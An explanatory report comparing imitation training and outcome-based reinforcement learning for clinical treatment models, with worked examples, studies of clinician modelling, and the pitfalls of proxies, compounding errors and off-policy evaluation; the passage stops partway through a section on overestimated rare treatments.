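# Training clinical decision models on clinicians' choices or on patients' outcomes

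## Two things a clinical model can be trained on

A clinical decision model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and returns advice, such as to order a scan, start a drug or change nothing. Developers build most of these models with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its answers fit a large set of past cases. The developers decide what the answers have to fit, and for treatment advice they have two main options. In imitation training, they fit the model to what clinicians did, so that it predicts and repeats clinicians' decisions. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning when the decisions are treatment choices. In outcome training, developers fit the model to what happened to the patients afterwards, so that it chooses the actions that led to the best measured results.

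A model that imitates clinicians learns what they know, including much that isn't in textbooks, but it also learns their shared mistakes. A model that learns from outcomes could in principle do better than the clinicians whose patients it learned from, provided that the records show what the treatments caused and the measured outcome is one that patients need.

### What one row of a hospital record holds

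Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions that maximize reward over time. One dataset that illustrates these terms comes from *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital to study when breathless patients should receive loop diuretics. These drugs clear fluid from the lungs by making the kidneys shed salt and water. The study divided each stay into windows, each of which is one row of the dataset. Most windows last 24 hours and start at 6 a.m., because doctors usually make their rounds soon after that.

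| Term | Meaning | In the diuretic data |
|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition at the time of a decision, as far as the record describes it | 243 numbers from the previous window, covering age, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, and fluid in and out |
| Action | What the clinicians then did | 1 if the patient received a loop diuretic, 0 if not |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient | Whether the patient left hospital alive or died there |
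| Reward | The number that outcome training tries to make as large as possible | 0 in every row but the last, then +100 for leaving alive or −100 for death |
| Policy | A rule that says which action to choose in each state | In no single row |

Clinicians also have a policy, even if none of them could write it out. Lee and colleagues estimated it by sorting the rows into 60 groups of similar states and counting how often the patient received the drug in each group. The result is a set of probabilities because doctors do not all treat similar patients the same way.

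None of the columns fully records what its name suggests. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that the state is an imperfect record of the patient's condition and that an "action" may be a doctor's order, whether or not anyone carried it out. The outcome column can also miss deaths after discharge. In the diuretic data, a patient who went home and died a week later counts as +100.

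### A hundred patients

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A hospital has records of 100 patients whose recorded states were very similar. Seventy received treatment A, and 56 of them (80%) survived. The other 30 received treatment B, and 27 of them (90%) survived.

Imitation training uses only the treatment column. Clinicians chose A in 70 of 100 cases, so the model recommends A for the next similar patient. Outcome training also uses the survival column. With a reward of +1 for survival and 0 for death, the average reward is 0.8 among patients who received A and 0.9 among those who received B, so the model recommends B.

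Researchers build both rules from real records. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) used records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. They first estimated *p*(*a* | *s*), the probability that clinicians choose treatment *a* for a patient in state *s*. One of their policies always picks the treatment with the highest probability. Another picks the treatment with the best average recorded outcome among the few most common for that state. For the 100 patients, the first policy picks A, and the second picks B if both treatments are among those it chooses from.

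Nobody has yet shown that B is the better treatment. With only 30 patients on B, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points. Doctors may also have reserved B for patients who were more likely to survive anyway, for some reason that isn't in the record. The model is using the 90% survival rate among those 30 patients as a forecast for a different patient.

### What the target can be

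Developers also train clinical models on targets that lie somewhere between a doctor's decision and a patient's survival, and people call several of these "outcomes."

The training target closest to pure imitation is the clinician's action itself, such as the drug a doctor prescribed or the ventilator setting a nurse chose. In Matsson and colleagues' arthritis data, the action is one of eight options, most of them drug classes.

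A clinician's judgement can be mistaken for a fact about the patient. When developers train a model to read scans, they need a correct answer for each scan, called the ground truth, and very often that answer is a specialist's reading of the scan. Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is one example. *The problem with the ‘truth’* observes that a model trained on an expert radiologist's labels may replicate that radiologist's opinion every time.

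*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a dental review, examined 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them (77%), the label was a human reading of the same image the model saw, or the paper left the label's origin unclear. Only two studies used the later results of treatment. These counts cover only the studies that the two reviewers identified, and the practice may be rarer in other specialties. Human readings are also unreliable. Two specialists who independently read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth. One commercial product line found 92.3% of the lesions that human readers had marked on the same images, but only 47.9% of those visible on three-dimensional scans. A high score against human readings therefore shows that a model agrees with readers who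 may have missed the disease.

A proxy is a measurement that stands in for the benefit people want. Drug regulators have long had to be careful about proxies, and their definitions work well here too. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Under the same glossary, a biomarker, such as a blood test or a tumour's size on a scan, does not measure any of these. When a trial uses a biomarker in place of a clinical outcome, it becomes a surrogate endpoint and needs evidence that it predicts the real benefit.

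The usual proxy in intensive care is the SOFA score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing, from 0 to 24 in total. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) describes a sepsis model whose reward is the SOFA score, which its developers chose over death because it is more immediate and finer-grained. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA for similar reasons. Death comes late and is recorded only as yes or no, so it gives a learning program little information. But part of the SOFA score depends on the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. A doctor can therefore change the score by changing the prescription, which is one way a reward can be badly chosen.

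A model can also be trained on outcomes that patients care about, such as being alive in a year, walking unaided or having less pain. Of these, hospital records capture survival most reliably. Measuring pain and daily function usually requires asking the patient, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group treats patients' answers as a separate type of measurement. Some outcome measurements also depend on clinicians' judgement. The group's glossary counts a clinician's rating of psoriasis severity as a way of assessing a clinical outcome, but says that most such ratings involve clinical judgement.

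Many models learn from a proxy or a judgement even though their developers describe them as learning from outcomes, and some mix these targets. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a model whose reward is +50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if not, plus 0.3 for every point by which the SOFA score falls along the way. Survival dominates the total, because even a fall from the worst SOFA score to the best would add only 7.2.

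The mixture is harder to separate in Tan, Chan and colleagues' *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). They had a language model read doctors' discharge summaries for sepsis patients and score each stay from 1 to 5, then derived the reward from those scores. Patients who died get a 1 or 2 and survivors get 3 to 5, but the score within each range depends on how a doctor described the stay and how the language model interpreted that description. They argue that a reward for survival alone ignores that two survivors can leave intensive care in very different condition.

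### One decision or a series

Each of the 100 patients faced a single choice. Some medical decisions are close to that, such as whether to treat an early lung tumour with surgery or radiotherapy. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term "contextual bandit problem" for a one-off choice that depends on the patient's state.

Much hospital treatment is a series of choices. For sepsis, Tan and colleagues use the now-usual setup. They divide each record into four-hour steps, up to 18 over three days, and describe the patient at each step with 48 variables. They group doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. A litre of fluid at one step changes the patient's condition at the next. It may improve blood pressure or add fluid to the lungs.

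For imitation training this makes little difference. Each row still pairs a state with an action, and the model learns to predict the action. Outcome training becomes much harder. Survival or death arrives once, at the end, and all 18 decisions share it. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the total reward over the whole stay, with later rewards shrunk a little:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a death seven steps ahead counts as about −93, compared with −100 for an immediate death. With γ this close to 1, the policy that maximises the sum is roughly the one that minimises deaths.

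Learning such a policy from past records, without trying anything on new patients, is called offline reinforcement learning. The records never cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible courses of treatment. With 25 actions available at each of 18 steps, there are about 10²⁵ possible courses, and Tan and colleagues had 25,370 intensive care stays to learn from. Any learned policy therefore has to combine pieces of many different patients' treatment.

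### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A model can be trained on outcomes and still give no guidance on treatment. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting what will happen from deciding what should be done, and most medical models that learn from outcomes only predict. Since 83 of the 100 patients lived, a model that ignored treatment would give the next patient an 83% chance of survival. That forecast is reasonable as long as doctors keep dividing such patients between A and B as they did before, but it gives no reason to prefer either treatment.

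People still use such forecasts to choose treatments, and this can do harm even when the forecasts are accurate. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) give an example from advanced lung cancer in *From algorithms to action*. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. A doctor who sees a short forecast might decide that radiotherapy to ease symptoms is no longer worth its burdens. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped most. They then die even sooner, and checking the model's accuracy does not reveal the harm.

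*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares two authors with that one, works out when this happens in a simple case. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, and doctors used to treat all of them alike. If the treatment helps everybody, or at least harms nobody, and the new rule reserves it for patients with a good forecast, the model will tell likely survivors from the rest at least as well after the rule takes effect as before. This is true even if everybody used to receive the treatment and the rule now withholds it from people who stood to benefit.

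A model can also look less accurate because it helped patients. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors who used to treat none of them start giving them a preventive drug that works. Many of the predicted heart attacks never happen, so the model looks less accurate than before. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might keep the lung cancer model and withdraw the heart attack model.

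The confusion persists in 2026. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of models for conditions such as multiple sclerosis, reports that most available models estimate how patients will fare under their current care. It warns that a high predicted risk does not show that a particular therapy would help.

Choosing between treatments A and B requires a forecast of the same patient's chance of survival with each. *From algorithms to action*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, calls this prediction under intervention. The resulting policy is to choose the treatment with the best forecast. The 80% and the 90% can be treated as such forecasts only if the patients who received A and those who received B were alike in whatever affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of survival. A trial that assigns treatments at random makes the groups alike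 on average, but anyone using ordinary hospital records has to argue that the groups were alike.

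## Copying clinicians, and when the copy does better than they do

In imitation training, the model takes the state from one row of the records and returns a probability for each available action. The training program compares these probabilities with the recorded action, computes a penalty called the loss, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The program repeats this for every row, usually going through the whole dataset many times.

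For choices among a fixed set of actions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, or log loss. The loss for each row is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the clinicians took. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so the penalty is largest when the model gave the clinicians' action a very low probability.

The 100 patients in the invented example look alike in the record, so the model has to give treatment A the same probability, *q*, for all of them. Seventy received A and 30 received B, which makes the average loss

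−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. Its lowest value, 0.61, is at *q* = 0.7, the proportion of patients who received A. For any set of records, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of clinicians' choices.

The model still needs a rule for turning probabilities into advice. It can sample, which means choosing at random in those proportions, so about 70 of the next 100 patients get A and 30 get B. Or it can always choose the most probable option, so all 100 get A. Developers of language models control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most probable option. This setting strongly affects whether a copy can do better than the clinicians it learned from.

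### Small errors over a series of decisions

For a one-off decision, how often a model departs from clinicians' choices on past patients is a fair forecast of how often it will do so on similar new ones. For a series of decisions, that forecast can be much too low. Suppose a sepsis model gives a litre more fluid than doctors would have. Four hours later, the patient may have more fluid in the lungs than any comparable patient in the records. The model has no examples of what doctors do in that situation, so its next choice is also more likely to be wrong, and the patient's condition moves further from anything in the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that in situations missing from the data, a learner has no information about what the expert would do or what each action would lead to.

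Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how fast mistakes can accumulate. Let ε be the probability that the model departs from the expert's choice in the states the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of steps. If a mistake had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be *T*ε. Because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, the expected number can be as high as *T*²ε. With 18 steps and an error rate of 1%, it can be as high as 3.24 instead of 0.18.

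The higher figure is an upper bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a simple case in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The paper's formula for that case gives about 1.5 mistakes over 18 steps, still eight times the naive forecast. The paper also shows that the total grows only in proportion to *T* if the model is accurate in the states it reaches itself and an expert who took over could recover quickly from its mistakes.

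Their method for this, called DAgger, is to run the model, collect the states it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the data and train again. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In a hospital it would mean letting an unfinished model treat patients, and developers who have only past records can't do it. The danger of reaching states outside the range of the records is smaller when a model advises and a doctor decides, because the doctor's actions then determine the next state and tend to keep the patient within that range. The danger returns if doctors routinely follow the advice.

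Doses are also hard to copy because they vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning that learns only from the expert's records. Errors stay limited if those records are spread widely enough around the expert's usual course. The problem is milder when actions come from a fixed list, and in some settings training with log loss stops the error from growing with the number of steps. Sorting sepsis doses into 25 combinations therefore helps in theory, although two patients in the same category can receive quite different amounts.

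The effect of accumulating errors depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), these errors substantially affected robots that learned from 100 demonstrations but only modestly affected those that learned from 200 to 1,000. Hospital datasets often hold thousands of stays, but patients differ from one another far more than repetitions of a robot's task do, so these results don't establish how much medical data would be safe.

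### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg (1970) found in *Man Versus Model of Man* that simple copies of clinicians were usually a little more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Everything above treats the expert's choice as correct and any departure from it as a mistake, and by that standard a copy could at best equal the expert.

Goldberg reasoned that a clinician "is not a machine". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to judge the same case differently on different days. A model that copied the clinician's general approach without this variation might be more accurate than the clinician, even if it wasn't trained on the correct answers.

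The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis (then the general term for disorders such as severe anxiety, in which patients can still tell what is real). Slightly under half were psychotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with varying experience rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the questionnaire scores.

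Goldberg then fitted a separate linear regression to each psychologist's ratings. Each regression predicts a rating by multiplying each of the 11 scores by a weight and adding the results. The fitting procedure picks the weights that bring these predictions closest to the psychologist's actual ratings, without using the diagnoses. This is imitation training with a very small model for each psychologist.

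The table gives the correlation of each set of ratings with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Simple formula fitted to the diagnoses | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
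| Typical psychologist | .28 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. A regression can look accurate because it is tested on the same cases it was fitted to, so Goldberg also built models on some of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the others. Models built on half the patients were more accurate in 86% of these comparisons, and models built on only a tenth were more accurate in 72%.

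Copying a typical psychologist raised the correlation only from .28 to .31. The formula that used the diagnoses reached .44, higher than any psychologist or copy achieved. It adds three of the scores and subtracts two others.

Goldberg judged accuracy against diagnoses that clinicians had made with more information than the 11 scores. The models therefore came closer than the psychologists did to the conclusions of better-informed colleagues. Goldberg didn't measure whether treatment helped any patient, so the study can't show that copying a doctor's prescriptions would make patients healthier.

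### When the model beats the judge

Goldberg explained the result with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. If *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth, then

*r*ⱼ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth, and *R*ₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high when the judge weights the scores roughly as the first sum does. *C* covers everything a weighted sum leaves out, and is positive if the judge picks up real patterns that depend on combinations of scores, such as one score mattering only when another is high.

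The model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so for the model *R*ₛ equals 1. The second half of the equation disappears, and the model's accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ. Subtracting one from the other shows that the model beats the judge when

*G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is the model's gain from applying the judge's weights the same way every time, and the right side is its loss from leaving out the judge's valid insights about combinations. For the typical psychologist, *G* was .68, *R*ₑ was .46, *R*ₛ was .77 and *C* was .08, so the gain was about .07 and the loss about .05.

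This was a hard test for the models because psychologists widely believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile and that adding up single scores would miss it. The low value of *C* suggests that most of what the psychologists saw in the patterns was noise.

The same equation explains why the average of all 29 psychologists did slightly better than its own model. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual inconsistency, which raised *R*ₛ to .89 and left less for a model to remove. The part of the averaged judgment that the weighted sum didn't capture was also more valid, with *C* at .13, so the model lost more by discarding it than it gained in consistency.

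A check reported in Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, makes it doubtful that the regressions had extracted the psychologists' expertise. Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 models for the same task with random weights, fixing in advance only whether a higher score should count for or against psychosis. These models had an average correlation of .30 with the diagnosis, almost the same as the .31 for models of psychologists. Giving every score equal weight produced a correlation of .34. Equal weights also beat the models of the judges in the four other prediction tasks that Dawes compared.

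The copies' advantage over the psychologists therefore came mainly from consistency. The psychologists' weights added very little once someone had chosen the 11 scores and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes argued that people's expertise lies in knowing what to look for, and that they are bad at combining what they find.

Later reviews support Goldberg's general finding, though less firmly for medicine. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) reviewed 249 tasks of many kinds and found that models of judges outperformed the judges on average in every group of tasks they examined. The advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise, and when they had to work out the relevant information themselves instead of reading it from a sheet. Doctors at the bedside usually have to work it out themselves, so studies on paper cases probably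 overstate what a copy would gain.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and reached a similar overall conclusion, but the medical results varied. Models of nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease better than the physicians did, by .07 on the correlation scale. For 123 physicians who judged the circulation of intensive care patients, the gain was .05. Models of 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant did worse than the practitioners, by .05. The prescribing study is the closest of the three to treatment advice, but it measured accuracy against a guideline expert's opinion rather than patients' outcomes.

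### Chess players and invented facts

Modern imitation models are far larger than Goldberg's regressions and usually learn from many people at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain when such a model can outperform every person it copies.

If all the experts face the same mix of cases and contribute equally to the data, a model that has learned their choices perfectly and samples from them provably can't outperform the best expert. It performs exactly as well as the average expert, and the best expert is at least as good as the average. Taking the most common choice can do better than the best expert because it works like a vote. If three doctors each choose correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time.

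Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models to predict the next move in online games, using only players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when they almost always played their most probable move. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often reasonable. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a great deal.

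The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player is more than carelessness. In common positions, the stronger players' moves also varied less, so a vote among them would correct less.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect denoising and describe two others, selection and generalisation. They studied all three using simulated experts that wrote short texts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could already have been trained on the facts.

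In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts and always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. This works because about 20 experts agree on the correct answer to any question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. When the model sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

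A choice between two treatments offers much less room for this, because all the doctors who are wrong choose the same treatment. The vote is then right only if more than half of the doctors are right.

Selection depends on who produces the data. Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts and had them write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model trained on their text was almost perfectly accurate, because most of the text on each topic came from experts who knew it. The same could be true of hospital records if cardiologists treat most of the heart failure and kidney specialists most of the kidney failure. A single model trained on all their decisions would then recommend what the relevant specialists usually do for each patient. If non-specialists treat most patients with a condition, the model's advice for that condition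 will mostly reflect their habits.

Generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could answer. For instance, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place. After training on single facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts, the model answered 34% of such cross-expert questions correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to more than 60%. The medical equivalent would be a patient with two diseases that no doctor in the records had treated together. The experiment was easier than the medical problem because its experts made no factual errors and the answer always followed from combining two facts. Drugs for two diseases, by contrast, can interact in ways that neither specialist's records contain.

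None of these effects means that the model has discovered a better treatment. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts, and Abreu and colleagues do not cover the discovery of new skills. A model that picks the most common choice will recommend only treatments that clinicians in the records used.

### Mistakes that most clinicians make

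Voting removes mistakes only if clinicians make different ones. Goldberg quotes a 1965 textbook on psychological testing, which warns that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information and weight it wrongly, a model of those judges will weight it wrongly too. Averaging more judges' ratings doesn't remove the shared part of the error, because it is the same in every rating. Abreu and colleagues similarly observe that when people write on subjects outside their expertise, their misconceptions are often common ones.

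Dawes describes a case in which the error lay in the overall judgement itself. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they had lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models of the doctors' ratings did no better than the doctors. But a regression that predicted survival directly from the doctors' feature scores did find a relationship. The doctors had recorded useful information and then combined it in a way that lost its value. Models of their ratings repeated this error, which could be detected only by using the survival times.

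Always choosing the most common treatment can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose the survival rates among the 100 patients reflect the treatments' effects, so B really is better. A model that samples from the clinicians' choices would save 83 of the next 100 patients on average, as many as the clinicians did. A model that always picks A would save only 80, because it never recommends the better treatment, which some of the clinicians chose. If hospitals followed its advice, their new records would contain no patients on B, so nobody could use them to find out that B was better.

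We can't tell from clinicians' choices alone whether the majority is right. We also have to use patients' outcomes, either by training the model on them or by copying only the cases that ended well. Each approach needs its own assumptions about why patients received the treatments they did.

### A policy built from the commonest choices

Matsson and colleagues treat variation between doctors partly as noise worth removing, and their arthritis and sepsis policies follow clinicians' most frequent choices. They fit a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the patient, to group patients who had similar chances of receiving each treatment. The policy then recommends the most common treatment in the patient's group. A doctor can read the tree and see why a patient received a particular recommendation, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

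For arthritis, they used one tree to predict whether a patient would change treatment and another to predict the next treatment, because patients usually stay on a drug that works. The policy can also keep the *k* most common treatments in each group and let the doctor choose among them. A larger *k* moves the policy closer to existing practice.

They chose this design largely because it is easier to test on old records. Estimating how a new policy would perform from patients treated under the old one is called off-policy evaluation. Matsson and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives each past patient the weight

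π(*a*₁ | *s*₁)/*p*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂)/*p*(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Here π is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy and *p* is its probability under clinicians' practice. A patient gets a weight of zero if their treatment departs at any step from what the new policy allows. If doctors make the most common choice 70% of the time at each of six steps, about 12% of patients will match a policy that always makes that choice. If the policy instead always makes a choice that doctors make 10% of the time, one patient in a million will match it, and the few who do will have very large weights.

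The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows it in brackets after each policy's estimated value, averaged over 50 random divisions of the data. Higher policy values are better. In arthritis they reflect lower disease activity, and in sepsis each survivor counts +100 and each death −100.

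| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded practice | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |
| Commonest treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| Best average outcome among the three commonest | 3.2 (17) | 85.3 (7) |
| Four reinforcement-learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 (3 to 7) | 67.3 to 89.3 (2 to 19) |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (1.3) | 97.9 (1.6) |

The last row's estimate that choosing sepsis treatment at random would save about 99% of patients is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Several of the reinforcement-learning estimates are based on only slightly more, so they can't show whether those policies are better or worse than clinicians.

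The policy of choosing the most common treatment has far more support in the data. In arthritis, its estimated advantage over current practice was clear across the 50 divisions. In sepsis, the advantage was about one extra survivor per 100 patients, but the estimates varied too much to distinguish it from zero. Allowing the three most common treatments raised the effective sample size in sepsis to 629, with an estimated value of 75.1.

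The comparison can be unfair even with a large effective sample. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that their records may leave out some of the reasons for doctors' choices. For instance, if patients with straightforward disease tend to receive the usual treatment, the policy may get credit for recoveries that were likely anyway.

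## Learning a treatment policy from patient outcomes

For a single decision, outcome training has to estimate the average reward when a patient in a given state receives each treatment. Researchers write this average as *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the patient's state, *a* is the treatment, and *Q* stands for "quality". For the 100 patients, *Q* is 0.8 for treatment A and 0.9 for treatment B, so the policy picks B, the treatment with the higher value.

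Real patients rarely share a state exactly, so developers fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the state and the treatment together. They then enter a new patient's state twice, once with each treatment, and compare the predictions. For a choice between two treatments, Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, write the regression as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *m*(*s*) + *a* *C*(*s*)

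where *a* is 0 for treatment A and 1 for treatment B. The term *m*(*s*) is the expected outcome with A, and *C*(*s*) is the difference that B makes. Only the sign of *C*(*s*) matters for the choice. If it is positive at age 50 and negative at age 85, the model recommends B for the younger patient and A for the older one.

A related method, advantage learning (A-learning), estimates *C*(*s*) without a full model of *m*(*s*), but it needs a model of how doctors chose treatments. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) explains that avoiding the full model of *m*(*s*) can make treatment recommendations less sensitive to a badly chosen regression.

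### Two decisions worked by hand

A second decision complicates the comparison, because the result of the first treatment depends partly on what doctors do next. Suppose a hospital has records of 400 similar patients, 200 given treatment C and 200 given treatment D. The next day, doctors left the treatment unchanged for patients who were better, and either waited or added a rescue drug for those who were worse.

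| First treatment | Next day | Second decision | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Better | No change | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| C | Worse | Wait | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| C | Worse | Rescue drug | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| D | Better | No change | 120 | 114 (95%) |
| D | Worse | Wait | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| D | Worse | Rescue drug | 20 | 16 (80%) |

Overall, 80.5% of patients survived after C and 77% after D. A model that compared survival by first treatment alone would choose C. But most patients who got worse after D never received the drug that seems to have worked so well for those who did receive it.

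Q-learning starts from the last decision. For a patient who is worse after D, *Q* is 0.4 for waiting and 0.8 for the rescue drug, so the best value is 0.8. For a patient who is worse after C, the best value is 0.5. Patients who are better have only one option, with a value of 0.9 after C and 0.95 after D.

The first decision then takes its value from these best values, averaged over how patients fared the next day:

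- *Q*(C) = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82
- *Q*(D) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89

The learned policy is to give D and add the rescue drug if the patient gets worse. Its estimated survival is 89%, higher than either group's in the records, because the calculation combines the early course of all the D patients with the later course of the few who received the rescue drug.

The general rule behind this calculation is the Bellman equation:

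*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward at this step, *s*′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in that state. The example used γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the two values become 0.81 and 0.88, and D's is still higher. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. Under this interpretation, rewards count over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95.

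Working backward is practical when there are few decisions and few states. For long stays, programs usually start with rough estimates and adjust them one row at a time:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − η) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η × [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose it is 0.1, the current estimate for D is 0.77, and the estimates for the second decision are already correct. A row in which a patient received D and got better moves the estimate to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.788. A row in which the patient got worse moves it from 0.77 to 0.773. The second update is the same even if doctors then waited and the patient died, because it uses the best estimated value of the next state, not what happened to that patient afterwards. After many rows, the estimate settles near 0.89.

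Building one estimate from another also carries errors back to earlier decisions. Wang and Tom show that even when a linear regression is exactly right for the last decision, it will usually be wrong for the one before. The best choice at the last decision switches at some point as patients' conditions vary, which puts a bend in the earlier *Q* that a straight line can't fit.

The learned policy also depends on how the state is defined. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Using the same patients and learning method, they then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of choices, and with 200 groups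 the agreement fell to 14%.

### Why rarely used treatments look too good

The maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose that all 25 treatments for a condition give an 80% chance of survival, and that doctors gave one treatment to 1,000 patients and each of the other 24 to five. The common treatment's recorded survival rate will be close to 80%. For each rare treatment, the chance that all five patients survived is 33%, so at least one of the 24 almost certainly has a perfect record. A program that picks the highest average will choose a treatment with a perfect record and forecast 100% survival.

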